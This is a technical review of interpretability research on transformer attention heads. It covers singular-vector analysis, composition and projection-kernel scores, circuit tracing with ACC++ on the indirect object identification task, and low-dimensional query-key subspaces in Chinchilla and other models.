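In the toy model, training moves the features as well as the singular vectors. With 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs for the head to detect, all 40 features in those pairs aligned with singular vectors, and the pairs that mattered more got larger singular values. In a smaller run, the query-side singular vector for the strongest pair aligned with its feature after about 1,500 training steps. By about step 4,000, the singular vector for the next pair had moved, and its feature then shifted abruptly, which is consistent with features turning perpendicular to those already aligned. The researchers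 prove a similar result for two pairs of features, one already aligned. If the loss penalises overlap between features, and a perpendicular arrangement can do the attention task equally well, the best arrangement has no overlap.

This probably doesn't carry over to a large model. The 40 features relevant to the head took up 40 of the 50 dimensions and left 10 for the other 60 features. That works for one head, but a large model has thousands of heads that share a residual stream, and they can't all have separate perpendicular directions. A language model's loss also has no explicit penalty for overlap, although overlap may well hurt the model's predictions. The researchers studied a single head and say it's an open question how singular vectors are divided among features across many heads.

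When the toy model's head had more feature pairs than dimensions (up to 10 pairs in 5 dimensions), the most important pairs each kept their own singular vector, and all the least important ones shared the weakest. The head can't tell the pairs that share a vector apart, so it may match a query feature from one with a key feature from another. This is fairly encouraging for an interpreter who mainly wants the important features. But a 128-dimensional head that uses 500 features would have about four per dimension, twice as many as in the most crowded toy case.

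### Sparse attention decomposition

Nobody has a list of a real model's true features to compare with its singular vectors, so the researchers test a consequence of alignment instead. An SVD of the QK matrix turns every attention score into a sum with one term per component:

x_iᵀ W_QK x_j = Σ_k σ_k (x_i · u_k)(v_k · x_j)

A term is large only if both the vector at position i extends far along u_k and the vector at position j extends far along v_k. If singular vectors match features, a head that attends because of one or two pairs of features should have one or two large terms and many small ones. This property is called sparse attention decomposition.

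Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so the researchers decompose the amount by which a token's score exceeds the average score of the other tokens. To measure sparsity, they square the average size of the terms and divide by the average of their squares. The result is 1 if all the terms are the same size, and 1/64 if only one of 64 terms is nonzero.

They applied this to Pythia-160M at 130 stages of training, using a prompt like the one about John and Mary. They looked at 12 heads that earlier researchers had linked to this task. On average the terms became much sparser during training, although some heads showed the effect only weakly. When they rotated the singular vectors at random but kept the singular values the same, the trend disappeared. A few large singular values therefore can't explain the sparsity, which must depend on how the directions in the weights relate to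 the text.

The largest terms often came from components with some of the *smallest* singular values. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) gives independent reason to expect this. It compared the singular values of weight matrices in BERT, Pythia and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with those of random matrices, and treated differences as signs of learning. It found such differences among both the largest and the smallest singular values, and the corresponding singular vectors overlapped considerably with the main directions in which activations vary. Anyone who keeps only a head's strongest components, or reads only the top few word lists, may therefore miss what matters most for a given prediction.

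The researchers also counted the fewest terms whose sum reaches the full difference in score. In Pythia-160M, this was typically 1 to 4 of the 64 terms. The count was also small for most of the heads they examined in GPT-2, over 128 prompts of the same kind. These counts probably make the decomposition look simpler than it is, because terms can be negative. If five terms are 3, 3, 3, −3 and −3, the total is 3 and a single term reaches it, although all five are equally large in magnitude. The sparsity measure avoids this problem because it would give these terms a value of 1. The researchers report the rotation test for the sparsity measure.

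This is reasonable evidence that singular vectors are a good basis for describing what a head does on this task. *Beyond Components* also reports that, on the same kind of task, a single head performs separate computations along different singular directions. But GPT-2 and Pythia-160M have at most 160 million parameters each, and completing sentences about who gave something to whom is a small part of what they do. Sparsity also doesn't show that each large term corresponds to one feature. The researchers mention that some singular vectors might instead match directions that a great many features share.

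If the result holds more widely, the directions that compression methods compute for each prompt might be mixtures of a few singular vectors from a fixed set, with the prompt determining which are active.

### Components of nearly equal strength

When two components have exactly the same singular value, SVD doesn't determine their directions. Rotating the two left singular vectors and the two right ones by the same angle, each pair within its own plane, leaves the matrix unchanged. When the values are only nearly equal, a tiny change to the weights can rotate the vectors a lot. For example, if a 2 by 2 matrix has 1.00 and 0.98 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, changing both zeros to 0.02 turns its singular vectors by 32 degrees. If the diagonal entries were 1.00 and 0.50, the same change would turn them by only about 2 degrees.

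Readers raised this objection to Millidge and Black, who replied that the singular values of the OV matrix they had plotted were reasonably well spaced. The objection is more concerning for larger models, which have flat spectra. If the singular values of Lee's 128-dimensional heads decline by a constant ratio, each is about 1.5% smaller than the one before. This is a rough inference from Lee's medians, but it implies that a perturbation of a percent or two could mix many neighbouring components.

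Individual singular vectors can be uninformative even when a head's function is as simple as copying. An OV matrix that copies everything in a 128-dimensional subspace equally well has 128 equal singular values, so its individual singular vectors are arbitrary, and so are the word lists derived from them. Either the eigenvalue test of Elhage and colleagues or the token pairs of Elhelo and Geva would show that the head copies.

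The rotation test on Pythia-160M rotated all the singular vectors at random, so it doesn't show how serious the problem is. A stricter test would mix only components with similar singular values. If this made the decomposition much less sparse, training must have picked out the individual directions. If the decomposition stayed about as sparse, it would be safer to interpret groups of neighbouring components together, since small changes to the weights barely affect the subspace that a well-separated group spans.

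## Tracing signals between heads through small subspaces

Even when a singular direction gives no readable list of words, we may be able to identify its role by finding the head that writes along it and the later head that reads it. Researchers have looked for such pairs mainly in one circuit of GPT-2 small, because they already knew which of its heads work together.

### The indirect object identification circuit

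The sentences about John and Mary mentioned earlier come from a task called indirect object identification (IOI). In "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", for example, the indirect object is "Mary". In 2022 Kevin Wang and four co-authors worked out which heads GPT-2 small uses for the task. Researchers write 8.6 for head 6 in layer 8, counting both from zero. Three kinds of head matter most.

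1. A duplicate-token head, such as 3.0, attends from the second "John" to the first and writes a signal that the name is a repeat.
2. The inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) attend from the last token, "to", back to the second "John". They pick up the repeat signal through their values, which is V-composition, and write to the residual stream at "to".
3. A mover head, such as 9.9, copies whichever token it attends to. The inhibition heads' output enters its query, which is Q-composition, and lowers its attention to "John". It therefore attends mostly to "Mary".

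### Repairing the composition score

The composition score measures how well the directions one head writes match those a later head reads. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found that heads that interact in the IOI circuit did not reliably score higher than random heads, so the score could not reliably pick out these partners from the weights alone.

The score fails because it mixes all of a head's components. Suppose two heads in GPT-2 small each have 64 equally strong components pointing in random directions. Their expected score is about 0.036. If we align one of the earlier head's output directions exactly with a direction the later head reads, the score rises only to about 0.039. Ordinary variation between trained heads can easily hide such a small difference. But if we score that component alone against the later head, the same alignment raises the score from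 about 0.036 to 0.125.

Merullo and colleagues therefore take the SVD of the earlier head's OV matrix and score each component separately against the later head's full matrix. They number components from zero in order of strength, so 8.6.2 is the third-strongest component of head 8.6. Its score with mover head 9.9 was 5 standard deviations above the average for head 8.6's components. For comparison, the largest of 64 draws from a normal distribution is typically about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. The other inhibition heads each had one dominant component too. Duplicate-token head 3.0 had two, and these separated repeated tokens from new ones quite well on long sequences of random tokens.

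A high score is evidence of a connection but doesn't show what the connection is for. Component 8.3.0 composes with mover head 9.9 more strongly than any other component in an earlier layer, yet it isn't part of the IOI circuit. Removing it changed 9.9's preference between the two names by less than 0.01. Head 8.3 seems to attend to words that could plausibly come next. When a sentence that mentions a book is followed by "I am reading the", the head puts about 35% of its attention on "book", but it puts only about 5% on a noun that doesn't suit the verb. When the researchers added a large multiple of 8.3.0's output direction to the residual stream, 9.9's attention to the word that 8.3 had picked rose from 9% to 12% on average, but the results were inconsistent across examples.

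Merullo and colleagues also report that the component scores expose almost the whole IOI circuit without running the model. However, they started from an inhibition component they already knew, and judged by eye whether the right heads stood out. Someone studying an unfamiliar model would have no known component to start from and no known circuit to check the results against.

### Steering along one dimension

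To test whether the components matter, Merullo and colleagues defined an inhibition score, which is head 9.9's attention to "Mary" minus its attention to the first "John". The score can range from −1 to 1 and averages about 0.7 in the intact model. Removing the highest-scoring component from a single inhibition head generally lowered the score by 7–14%, although removing the one in head 7.3 had little effect.

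These drops are modest, but the other inhibition heads were still working each time. In another experiment, the researchers kept only one component in each inhibition head. The inhibition score was about 0.3 when they kept the components that compose best with head 9.9, but only 0.04 when they kept those with the largest singular values, so singular values are a poor guide to which component carries the signal. Even the best-composing components lose more than half of the effect on their own, so a single dimension doesn't fully describe what these heads contribute.

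Merullo and colleagues tested what the signal means by steering the model on 200 IOI prompts, half with the right answer as the first name and half with it as the second. They replaced the output of head 8.10 with a multiple of the output direction of 8.10.1. A negative multiple shifted the mover head's attention away from the first name, and a positive multiple shifted it away from the second, regardless of which name was correct. The replacement vector came from the weights and contained no information about the prompt, so the direction must encode a position in the list of names. Random heads and components with other functions did not have this effect.

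Steering a small subspace can be misleading, though, because the intervention may change the answer through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, which researchers call a subspace illusion. Merullo and colleagues checked for this by patching only the inhibition subspaces between pairs of nearly identical prompts. This removed 97.5% of the correct name's lead over the other name and flipped the model's answer 35% of the time. In earlier work on the illusion, a baseline method had achieved −8% and 0%, while a direction optimised to change the answer achieved 111.5% and 45.1%. The directions found from the weights did nearly as well as the optimised one, which is good evidence that GPT-2 uses them to choose between names.

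On ordinary web text, the inhibition heads were most active in lists. At the end of "serotonin, dopamine, and", for example, they attended to the earlier items, which presumably helps the model avoid repeating them.

Merullo and colleagues then asked whether this channel also limits the model on longer lists. In their Laundry List task, a prompt names 3 to 20 objects to buy, then repeats all but one in a different order, and the model must supply the missing one. GPT-2 small does worse as the list grows, and is biased towards the last object whether or not it is correct. With one inhibition direction, the researchers could steer the mover head only to the first or last object. With three, they could also steer it to the objects in between. They tried 21 strengths along each of the three directions, or 9,261 combinations, and found that the space was divided into wedges, one for each position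 in the list. At around nine or ten objects, the wedges became small and started to break up, which may partly explain why long lists are hard for the model.

Setting the three components to the region for the right answer often improved accuracy by over 20%. With three objects, accuracy rose from 64% to 86%. With eight, it reached about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four. The experimenter has to know where the answer is in the list, so this isn't a practical fix, but the result suggests that the mover head could often find the right object if the inhibition heads supplied a better signal.

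A similar channel exists in Pythia-160M, where inhibition head 6.6 acts on mover head 9.5 mainly through one component, 6.6.2. Adding this component to the same head at earlier stages of training strengthened inhibition, and subtracting it weakened inhibition. But Pythia uses rotary encodings, and Merullo and colleagues say they couldn't calculate Q- or K-composition scores for models that use them.

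### The missing channel for induction heads

Merullo and colleagues found narrow channels for Q- and V-composition but not for K-composition. When they tested K-composition between a previous-token head, 4.11, and an induction head, 5.5, no component stood out. This is a serious gap because induction heads depend on K-composition, and explaining induction heads was the main success of the 2021 analysis.

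One plausible explanation is that the signal takes up many dimensions. An inhibition head only needs to distinguish the first name from the second, whereas a previous-token head needs to pass on which of about 50,000 tokens came before. If the previous-token head uses most of its 64 dimensions for this, many of its components will match what the induction head reads, and none will be an outlier. The total overlap between the two heads' subspaces should then be large.

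*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* proposes a score for this kind of overlap. It starts with the smallest angle θ₁ between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. It then finds the smallest angle θ₂ among vectors perpendicular to the first pair, and so on for all d_head dimensions. The projection kernel is the sum of the squared cosines:

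PK = cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + … + cos²θ_d_head

If two 64-dimensional subspaces share ten dimensions and are otherwise perpendicular, their projection kernel is 10. For two random subspaces of that size in GPT-2 small, its expected value is 64²/768, or about 5.3. Unlike the composition score, the projection kernel gives every direction equal weight, whatever its singular value. For K-composition, it compares W_O in the earlier head directly with W_K in the later one, so W_V and W_Q don't affect it.

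In a two-layer attention-only model, the projection kernel was large only between the two main previous-token heads and the top induction head. The composition score was high for just one of those two pairs. In GPT-2 small, the 20 highest projection kernels for K-composition included links from previous-token heads, such as 4.11, to induction heads. The connection that Merullo and colleagues couldn't find in individual components appears in the weights when we compare whole subspaces. This is consistent with a wide channel, though neither study tested how many dimensions the induction signal needs.

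The projection kernel paper also ranked all 9,504 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small and measured how well the ranking identifies the 36 heads with known roles related to the IOI task. It used the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.25 for a random one, since 36 of the 144 heads count as correct.

| Model | Projection kernel | Composition score |
|---|---|---|
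| GPT-2 small | 0.395 | 0.265 |
| BLOOM-560M | 0.268 | 0.141 |
| Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct | 0.251 | 0.190 |

These are averages over the three kinds of composition. The composition score does barely better than chance in GPT-2 small, as Merullo and colleagues also found. The projection kernel is clearly better but far from reliable. For V-composition in GPT-2 small it scored 0.289, while a general-purpose measure of matrix similarity scored 0.428. A method also gets credit on this test for finding heads with known roles, whether or not the two heads in a pair communicate. Some connections that Wang and colleagues reported, such as those from duplicate-token heads to the keys of inhibition heads, had small projection kernels.

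The projection kernel can't replace scoring individual components either. A perfect one-dimensional channel adds less than 1 to the overlap of 5.3 expected between random subspaces, so it's easy to miss among trained heads, whose overlaps vary for many other reasons. A researcher would need component scores to look for narrow signals and subspace overlap to look for wide ones, and wouldn't know in advance which kind to expect.

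### Finding the signal behind one attention weight

All these scores use only the weights, so they are the same for every prompt. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (Franco and Crovella, 2024) instead studies which components a head uses when it attends from one particular token to another. It relies on sparse attention decomposition, the tendency for a few terms in an attention score to dominate.

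To choose those terms, they treat the largest set whose sum is zero or less as "noise" and the rest as the "signal". If the terms are 6, 4, 1, 1 and −2, the last three sum to zero, so the signal is the 6 and the 4. In GPT-2 small on IOI prompts, the signal typically had 20 terms or fewer, and often two or three. Franco and Crovella then calculated how much each earlier head had written along the signal's directions at the two tokens. Repeating this for the earlier heads traces a circuit backwards through the model.

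Tracing takes only one run of the model and, unlike patching, needs no second prompt for comparison. It also avoids the problem of backup heads because it ablates nothing. However, the first version covered only 256 IOI prompts of 14 to 20 tokens, left out MLPs, and considered only heads that put over half their attention on a single token other than the first.

Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, made the goal more precise and called their method attention-causal communication (ACC). Their goal is to find the smallest set of earlier components, and the smallest subspace, such that the head wouldn't have attended to the token if those components hadn't written to that subspace. To avoid dealing with softmax directly, they measured how far a token's score exceeds the average score of the others.

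That approximation can include irrelevant signals. Suppose a head can attend to ten tokens, the target and one rival both score 5, and the rest score 0. One signal adds 2 to the target's score alone, and another adds 2 to both the target's and the rival's. Their measured contributions are similar, at 2 and about 1.8. But removing the first signal reduces the target's attention from 49% to 11%, while removing the second reduces it only to 42%.

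ACC++, which *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* introduced in February 2026, evaluates the softmax itself. It works in four steps.

1. Choose a head and a pair of tokens between which it attends.
2. Split the residual stream at the attending token into the outputs of all earlier components, including the embedding and the MLPs.
3. Project each output onto each of the QK matrix's query-side singular directions. Every combination of component and direction is a candidate signal. For a head in the last layer of GPT-2 small, 144 outputs and 64 directions give 9,216 candidates.
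4. Estimate how much each candidate raises the attention weight, using gradients averaged as all the scores grow from zero to their actual values. Remove the candidates with the largest estimates, one at a time, until the weight drops below a threshold.

The same procedure on the key side finds signals at the attended tokens. The threshold depends on how many tokens the head could attend to. In the main IOI experiments, it was 2.5 times the weight each token would get under uniform attention, so with 20 tokens the weight had to fall below 12.5%. To build a circuit, ACC++ starts with the components that directly affect the answer's logit and works backwards, repeating the search for every head it reaches.

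For models with rotary encodings, ACC needed a different QK matrix for each distance between tokens. ACC++ uses the single-matrix method described earlier. The researchers applied ACC++ to GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. The table gives the average number of connections in an IOI circuit and the share of signals that passed an automated interpretability test.

| Model | Connections, ACC | Connections, ACC++ | Interpretable signals |
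|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 639 | 154 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 354 | 147 | 50% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 7,086 | 215 | 31% |

Most ACC++ signals used a single singular direction. Ablating these signals substantially affected IOI performance, much more than ablating random signals did. It's also encouraging that the circuits in Gemma-2 2B are only about 40% larger than those in GPT-2 small, although Gemma-2 2B has well over ten times as many parameters.

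The interpretability results are less encouraging. For each signal, a language model generated a short description from the passages that activated the signal most strongly. A language model then evaluated whether the description fitted these passages better than random ones. A signal counted as interpretable if the difference was statistically significant. This is a weak criterion, yet more than two-thirds of the signals in Gemma-2 2B did not meet it. Three models from different families are too few to establish that larger models have less interpretable signals, but the results give no reason to expect clearer ones.

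A trace also omits important information. ACC++ can find that an MLP wrote a signal, but it doesn't trace what caused the MLP to write it. Each connection explains why a head attended where it did, but not what the head then passed on through its values. An account of IOI needs both, since the inhibition heads receive the repeat signal by V-composition.

### How circuits vary between prompts

ACC++ produces a separate circuit for each prompt, so the researchers could compare circuits for different versions of the same task. They varied the order of the two names and used 15 wordings, then grouped circuits that shared many connections and singular directions.

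GPT-2 small's circuits formed two clear groups, depending on whether the right answer was the first or second name, and wording made little difference. Pythia-160M's circuits formed more groups, each small, according to the prompt's wording. Averaging a circuit over many prompts would hide both patterns.

In GPT-2 small, mover head 9.9 appears in both groups but receives different signals. In the prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads write a signal at "Kelly" that the automated description calls "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes a signal at "to", and 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because the two signals match. When the right answer is the first name, the signals have vaguer descriptions, such as tokens in parallel structures that repeat an earlier element. The signals that 9.9 receives at "to" in the two cases have a negative cosine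 similarity, so they point in partly opposite directions. This agrees well with the steering experiments, where opposite ends of one direction made the mover head avoid the first or the second name.

The researchers also translated IOI prompts into Spanish, French and Portuguese and ran them through mGPT, a multilingual model. Circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then by language. Many heads took part in every language, but some of the signals they received were specific to one language. More closely related languages had more similar circuits, with correlations of 0.83 for syntactic distance and 0.88 for genealogical distance. However, four languages give only six pairs to compare.

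This sensitivity to the prompt makes it harder to use any fixed subspace. Knowing that 9.9 is a mover head, or even which of its directions mattered on one sentence, isn't enough to predict how it will select a token on another. The variation does follow a pattern researchers can describe, and they found it on a task that many earlier studies had treated as having a single circuit.

### Learning which directions to keep

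Another way to find the relevant directions is to learn them. *Beyond Components* takes the SVD of every QK, OV and MLP matrix in GPT-2 small and gives each singular direction a weight between 0 and 1. The model's parameters stay fixed while training adjusts these weights to keep the predictions close to the originals with as few active directions as possible. For the OV and MLP matrices, the method replaces the part the weights remove with the corresponding part from a slightly different prompt, much as in activation patching.

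| Task | Directions kept | Same answer as the original | Accuracy (original model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 8.7% | 77% | 70% (79%) |
| Gender of pronouns | 3.2% | 86% | 75% (77%) |
| Greater-than | 4.8% | 33% | not reported |

Removing so many directions has a larger effect than the paper suggests when it calls the effect minimal. On the greater-than task, where the model has to supply a number larger than the one given in the prompt, the reduced model gave the same answer as the original only a third of the time. Many of its different answers may still have been correct, since any larger number will do, but we can't tell without an accuracy figure. The 9% of directions in the IOI explanation is not necessarily a small number either. GPT-2 small has about 37,000 directions in these matrices, so if the 9% applies to that total, the explanation still contains over 3,000.

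The selected directions were concentrated in heads that earlier studies had linked to IOI, and they preserved the model's predictions much better than the same number of random directions or directions with the largest singular values. This matches the finding that the inhibition signal doesn't use each head's strongest component.

The paper also examines head 9.6, another mover head, and describes different roles for three of its directions. The first responds 20 to 25 times as strongly to the first token in a text as to later ones. The seventh gives positive values to names (3.5 on average) and negative values to words for actions (−4.4 on average). The 28th responds strongly to names, often more so at their first mention. These patterns suggest that the head may have several functions. But in such uniform sentences, names differ from verbs in position and capitalisation as well as in meaning.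 The paper also acknowledges that it hasn't fully established what each direction causes.

### Evidence outside small models and templates

Gemma-2 2B is the largest model in which any of these studies traced signals between heads. Merullo and colleagues looked for channels only in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, and the projection kernel paper used models with fewer than a billion parameters. It warns that its method may not apply directly to models whose heads share keys and values, which now include most large models. In Qwen2-0.5B, this sharing gave many heads identical scores when the researchers tried to identify which ones act as hubs.

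The range of tasks is just as narrow. IOI, the pronoun and greater-than tasks, and the Laundry List all use short templated prompts with one clearly correct continuation. The ACC++ paper also traces two other prompts in Gemma-2 2B, one of which asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, but these traces illustrate the method's output and don't test its accuracy. The observations of inhibition heads on web text are broader, but they show where the heads attend, not whether the same small subspaces control what happens next.

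Merullo and colleagues ran the Laundry List task on larger models, up to 6.9 billion parameters. Accuracy still fell as lists grew, though more slowly, and Pythia 6.9B did well up to about ten objects. They didn't look for an inhibition channel in these models, and they leave open whether larger models use a higher-capacity version of the same mechanism or solve the task in a fundamentally different way.

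## Low-dimensional queries and keys in larger models

In 2023, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind had already found small subspaces in Chinchilla, a model far larger than Gemma-2 2B, with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and 64 heads per layer (*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*). They decomposed activations instead of weights. They recorded the queries and keys that certain heads computed on real prompts, and looked for the few directions along which these vectors varied most. This tests whether a head uses only a few directions on those prompts, so it can succeed even in heads whose weights have a flat spectrum.

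### From 5,120 heads to 45 components

The prompts came from MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on subjects from high school biology to professional accounting. Each prompt gives a question and four answers labelled A to D, and ends with "Answer: (", so the next token should be a letter. With five worked examples in the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model chose the right letter 68% of the time. Models in the same family with 1 and 7 billion parameters scored 25% and 26%, about the same as guessing, so the researchers could only study this behaviour in a large model. They used six subjects that Chinchilla does well on, and looked only at how it gets from the text of the right answer to its letter.

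With the final normalisation frozen, a single run is enough to compute the direct effect of each of the 5,120 heads and 80 MLP layers on the logits. A component that writes f at the last token adds W_U f / RMS to the logits, where RMS is the root mean square of the final residual stream's entries. Lieberum and colleagues then subtracted each component's average effect on the four letters. A head that adds 2 to the logit of A and nothing to the others therefore has a net effect of 1.5 on A, and a component that raises all four equally has no net effect.

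Thirty-two heads and 13 MLP layers supplied 80% of the positive direct effect on the right letter, averaged over 128 prompts. To test these 45 components together, the researchers ran the model on one prompt and replaced the components' outputs with those from another prompt that had a different right answer. This was enough to recover most of the model's accuracy on the second prompt.

Patching one component at a time gave messier results. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and on prompts where B was right, almost all of the 45 components had a negative total effect. Lieberum and colleagues couldn't explain this, but they suspect that backup behaviour is partly responsible.

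The heads fall into several groups according to where they attend from the last token. Some attend about equally to all four letters, and some mostly to one particular letter, regardless of which answer is correct. Another group attends to the last few tokens and may amplify information that is already there. The "correct letter" heads are the most interesting, because they attend to the letter of the right answer and raise its logit. The head with the largest direct effect, L40 H62 (head 62 in layer 40), is one of these.

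In the prompt, each letter comes before its answer, so the vector at the letter's position can't contain any information about whether that answer is right. The model must get this information from somewhere else. Much of it seems to come from L24 H18, which attends from the last token to the end of the right answer's text. Its output feeds into the queries of the correct letter heads, which is Q-composition. (Later letters can carry information about earlier answers, and one of the other heads may use this.)

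Later work on smaller models also suggests that choosing an answer and choosing a letter are separate steps. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) trained linear classifiers on the residual streams of Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. The classifiers could identify the position of the winning answer as soon as the model had processed the last option, but they could identify the letter only near the end of the prompt. When the researchers shuffled the letters, the classifiers at the end of the options still identified the position but no longer the letter. Editing the signal there barely changed the model's output. The edit worked only at the last token, so the earlier signal doesn't directly control the answer.

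### Three dimensions for four letters

For each correct letter head, Lieberum and colleagues collected the query at the last token and the keys at the four letters, over 1,024 prompts. They wrote each query as the average query q̄ plus a deviation δq, and each key as k̄ + δk. The score is then

q · k = q̄ · k̄ + δq · k̄ + q̄ · δk + δq · δk

The first two terms are the same for all four letters, so they can't favour one of them. The third could favour one only if the keys alone indicated which answer was right, and measurements showed that they didn't. That leaves the last term, the product of the two deviations.

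The researchers pooled the deviations of queries and keys, applied SVD, and kept the three strongest directions, which accounted for about 65–80% of the variance, depending on the head. To test whether these three directions were enough, they took the queries and keys from a prompt with a different right answer, reduced them to three dimensions, and patched the resulting attention into the correct letter heads. This had the same effect on the model's loss as patching with all the dimensions.

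So three of a head's 128 dimensions are enough to choose between the letters. The head needs more than these three, because the reduced version also keeps the average query and key, which probably help the head attend to letters at all. The researchers also left attention to all other tokens unchanged.

The number three is also less remarkable than it sounds, because the keys formed only four clusters, one for each letter, arranged like the corners of a tetrahedron. Any four points fit in a three-dimensional space, so three dimensions would have been enough to separate the centres of the clusters however the head worked. But we couldn't have known without the experiment that the queries for each letter pointed in roughly the same direction as its keys, when they could have varied along other dimensions, or that discarding the variation within clusters did no harm. We would learn much more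 about how few dimensions such a head can use from a test with ten or twenty options.

Evidence from compression methods had left it unclear whether the useful directions carry over from one text to another. Encouragingly, one set of directions worked for questions from six subjects, so they carried over here, at least within a fixed format.

### How far the "Nth item" reading goes

In these prompts, the second answer always has the label B, so a direction that picks it out might represent "second item", "labelled B" or a mixture of the two. Lieberum and colleagues guessed that the subspace encoded "Nth item in a list" and tested this by changing the prompts while keeping the directions found on the original prompts.

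Replacing the line breaks between answers with full stops or semicolons made no significant difference, and neither did removing the opening line about a highly knowledgeable AI. With random capital letters as labels, such as O, E, B and P, the three dimensions did clearly worse than the full heads, recovering a third to a half of the loss. With the labels 1 to 4, the correct letter heads no longer seemed to contribute. Chinchilla did poorly on these prompts even without any intervention, so the approximation did not cause this. The heads' attention to the numbers was close to zero, although the values at those positions seemed intact.

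The geometry suggests that the problem is shorter deviations. In L40 H62, the deviations for the second label pointed in a similar direction whatever that label was, but they were shorter for random letters and shortest for numbers. The score depends on the product of the query and key deviations, so it falls when they shrink. Suppose the right letter scores 6 and the other three score 0, so that it gets 99% of the attention among the four. If its query and key deviations both shrink by half, its score falls to 1.5 and its share to about 60%, even though both still point the right way.

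The researchers therefore call "Nth item" only a partial explanation. The subspace generalises to some extent but also depends on the particular labels. It might encode the identity of the letters as well as their order. Or it might encode only order, but more weakly for unusual lists because lists labelled A to D are much more common in training data. The experiments don't distinguish between these possibilities, but they make it unlikely that the head attends to a fixed position in the text, since the prompts had different lengths.

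Lieberum and colleagues also tried to summarise the heads in a few lines of pseudocode, naming the keys "item_nums" and the query "correct_item_num". They accept that these names are only approximately right, and that details missing from the code probably matter for unusual inputs such as a list labelled 1, 2, C and D. The pseudocode falls well short of predicting the heads' behaviour on arbitrary inputs.

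The values are more specialised. Three dimensions held 80–90% of their variance, but using these dimensions with other labels gave poor results. We would expect this if the values carry the identity of the letter that the head copies.

In a LessWrong post sharing the paper under the same title, co-author Nanda wrote that standard techniques had "basically continued to work" at this size, but that finding the circuit had been a "many month manual slog". He guessed that features are messy in models of every size. A commenter offered a plausible reason: training doesn't push a model to rely on one clean feature when it can use "nth item" and "labelled A" together.

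Models seem to vary in how much they rely on the labels. Wong and colleagues found that shuffling the labels substantially changed how Qwen3 8B represented the options, while Llama 3.2 3B depended more on the options' order in the list. *Listening to the Wise Few* (2024) used the query-key scores of individual heads in LLaMA-2 7B to choose answers. Changing the option symbols lowered the accuracy of the four best heads, but another head remained stable. Some heads may therefore have a more general version of the mechanism, though that experiment didn't test whether it is low-dimensional.

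### Separating one feature from the others

SVD of the queries and keys finds whatever varies most, so it can't separate order from label if they vary together. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that starts from a particular feature.

1. Take a query, one key that matches it on the feature, and one that doesn't. Otherwise the two keys should be as alike as possible.
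2. Multiply the query by each key to get a table, q kᵀ, with d_head rows and d_head columns. Average these tables over many examples, separately for matched keys (C⁺) and unmatched keys (C⁻).
3. Subtract one average from the other: ΔC = C⁺ − C⁻.
4. Apply SVD to ΔC. This gives a set of directions for queries and a corresponding set for keys. The researchers take the feature's rank to be the number of components needed to reach 99% of the variance.

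For example, say queries and keys have two coordinates, one for colour and one for shape, each +1 or −1 at random. If the query is (a, b), a key that matches it on colour is (a, c), and a key that doesn't is (−a, c). The difference between the two tables has rows (2a², 0) and (2ab, 0). Since a² is always 1 and ab averages zero, ΔC has a 2 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. It has rank 1, and its direction is colour. Shape doesn't appear in ΔC because both keys have the same shape.

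Lee and colleagues derive the general result for a toy task. The input is 16 items, each of which contains two hidden features and one of ten class labels. A "selector" contains the same two features as one of the items, but embedded by different random matrices, and a single attention head has to find that item and output its class. If z is the value of the first feature in the query, z′ is a value that doesn't match it, and B₁ and A₁ are the matrices that embed this feature in selectors and items, then

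ΔC = W_Q B₁ (E[z zᵀ] − E[z z′ᵀ]) A₁ᵀ W_Kᵀ

where E means the average over examples. The second feature doesn't appear. This depends on the two features being independent and averaging zero, and on the head's keys ignoring the class labels. In real text, anything that tends to accompany the feature will also end up in ΔC. If the fruits in a set of prompts were usually plural and the vehicles usually singular, the "fruit" direction would partly encode grammatical number.

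The researchers trained heads with 8 or 16 dimensions on this task. When the two features together needed fewer dimensions than the head had, the method recovered the rank of each. One feature consisted of three independent binary values, and in its subspace the queries and keys clustered at the same eight corners of a cube. When the researchers swapped the correct item's key components in the two subspaces with those of another item, all the attention moved to the other item. Swapping components in random subspaces of the same size had much less effect.

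The method stopped recovering the right ranks when a head had too few dimensions for its features and stored them in superposition. This could be a serious limitation for large models, whose heads may use many more features than they have dimensions. The toy heads also sometimes split what the experimenter had defined as one multidimensional feature into its independent parts, treating it as several features. ΔC can't detect this, because it uses the experimenter's definition of the feature.

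### Categories, order and identity

Lee and colleagues applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, starting with filter heads, which attend to the items in a list that satisfy a request such as "find the fruit". Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) had identified these heads in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*. They patched the heads' queries from a prompt that asked for one category into a prompt that had a different list and asked for another category. The model then chose an item of the first category 86% of the time. Although the researchers had found the heads using categories of objects, patching the same heads worked almost as well for people's professions (84%). It rarely worked for rhymes (4%).

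The match also depends on the keys. After patching the queries, the researchers swapped the keys of two items, and 78% of the time the model chose the item that had received the matching key. Preventing 79 filter heads from attending to the list reduced accuracy from 100% to 22.5%, whereas doing the same to random heads left it at 99.6%. The patched queries had almost no effect when the question came before the list, apparently because the model could then mark each matching item as it read it.

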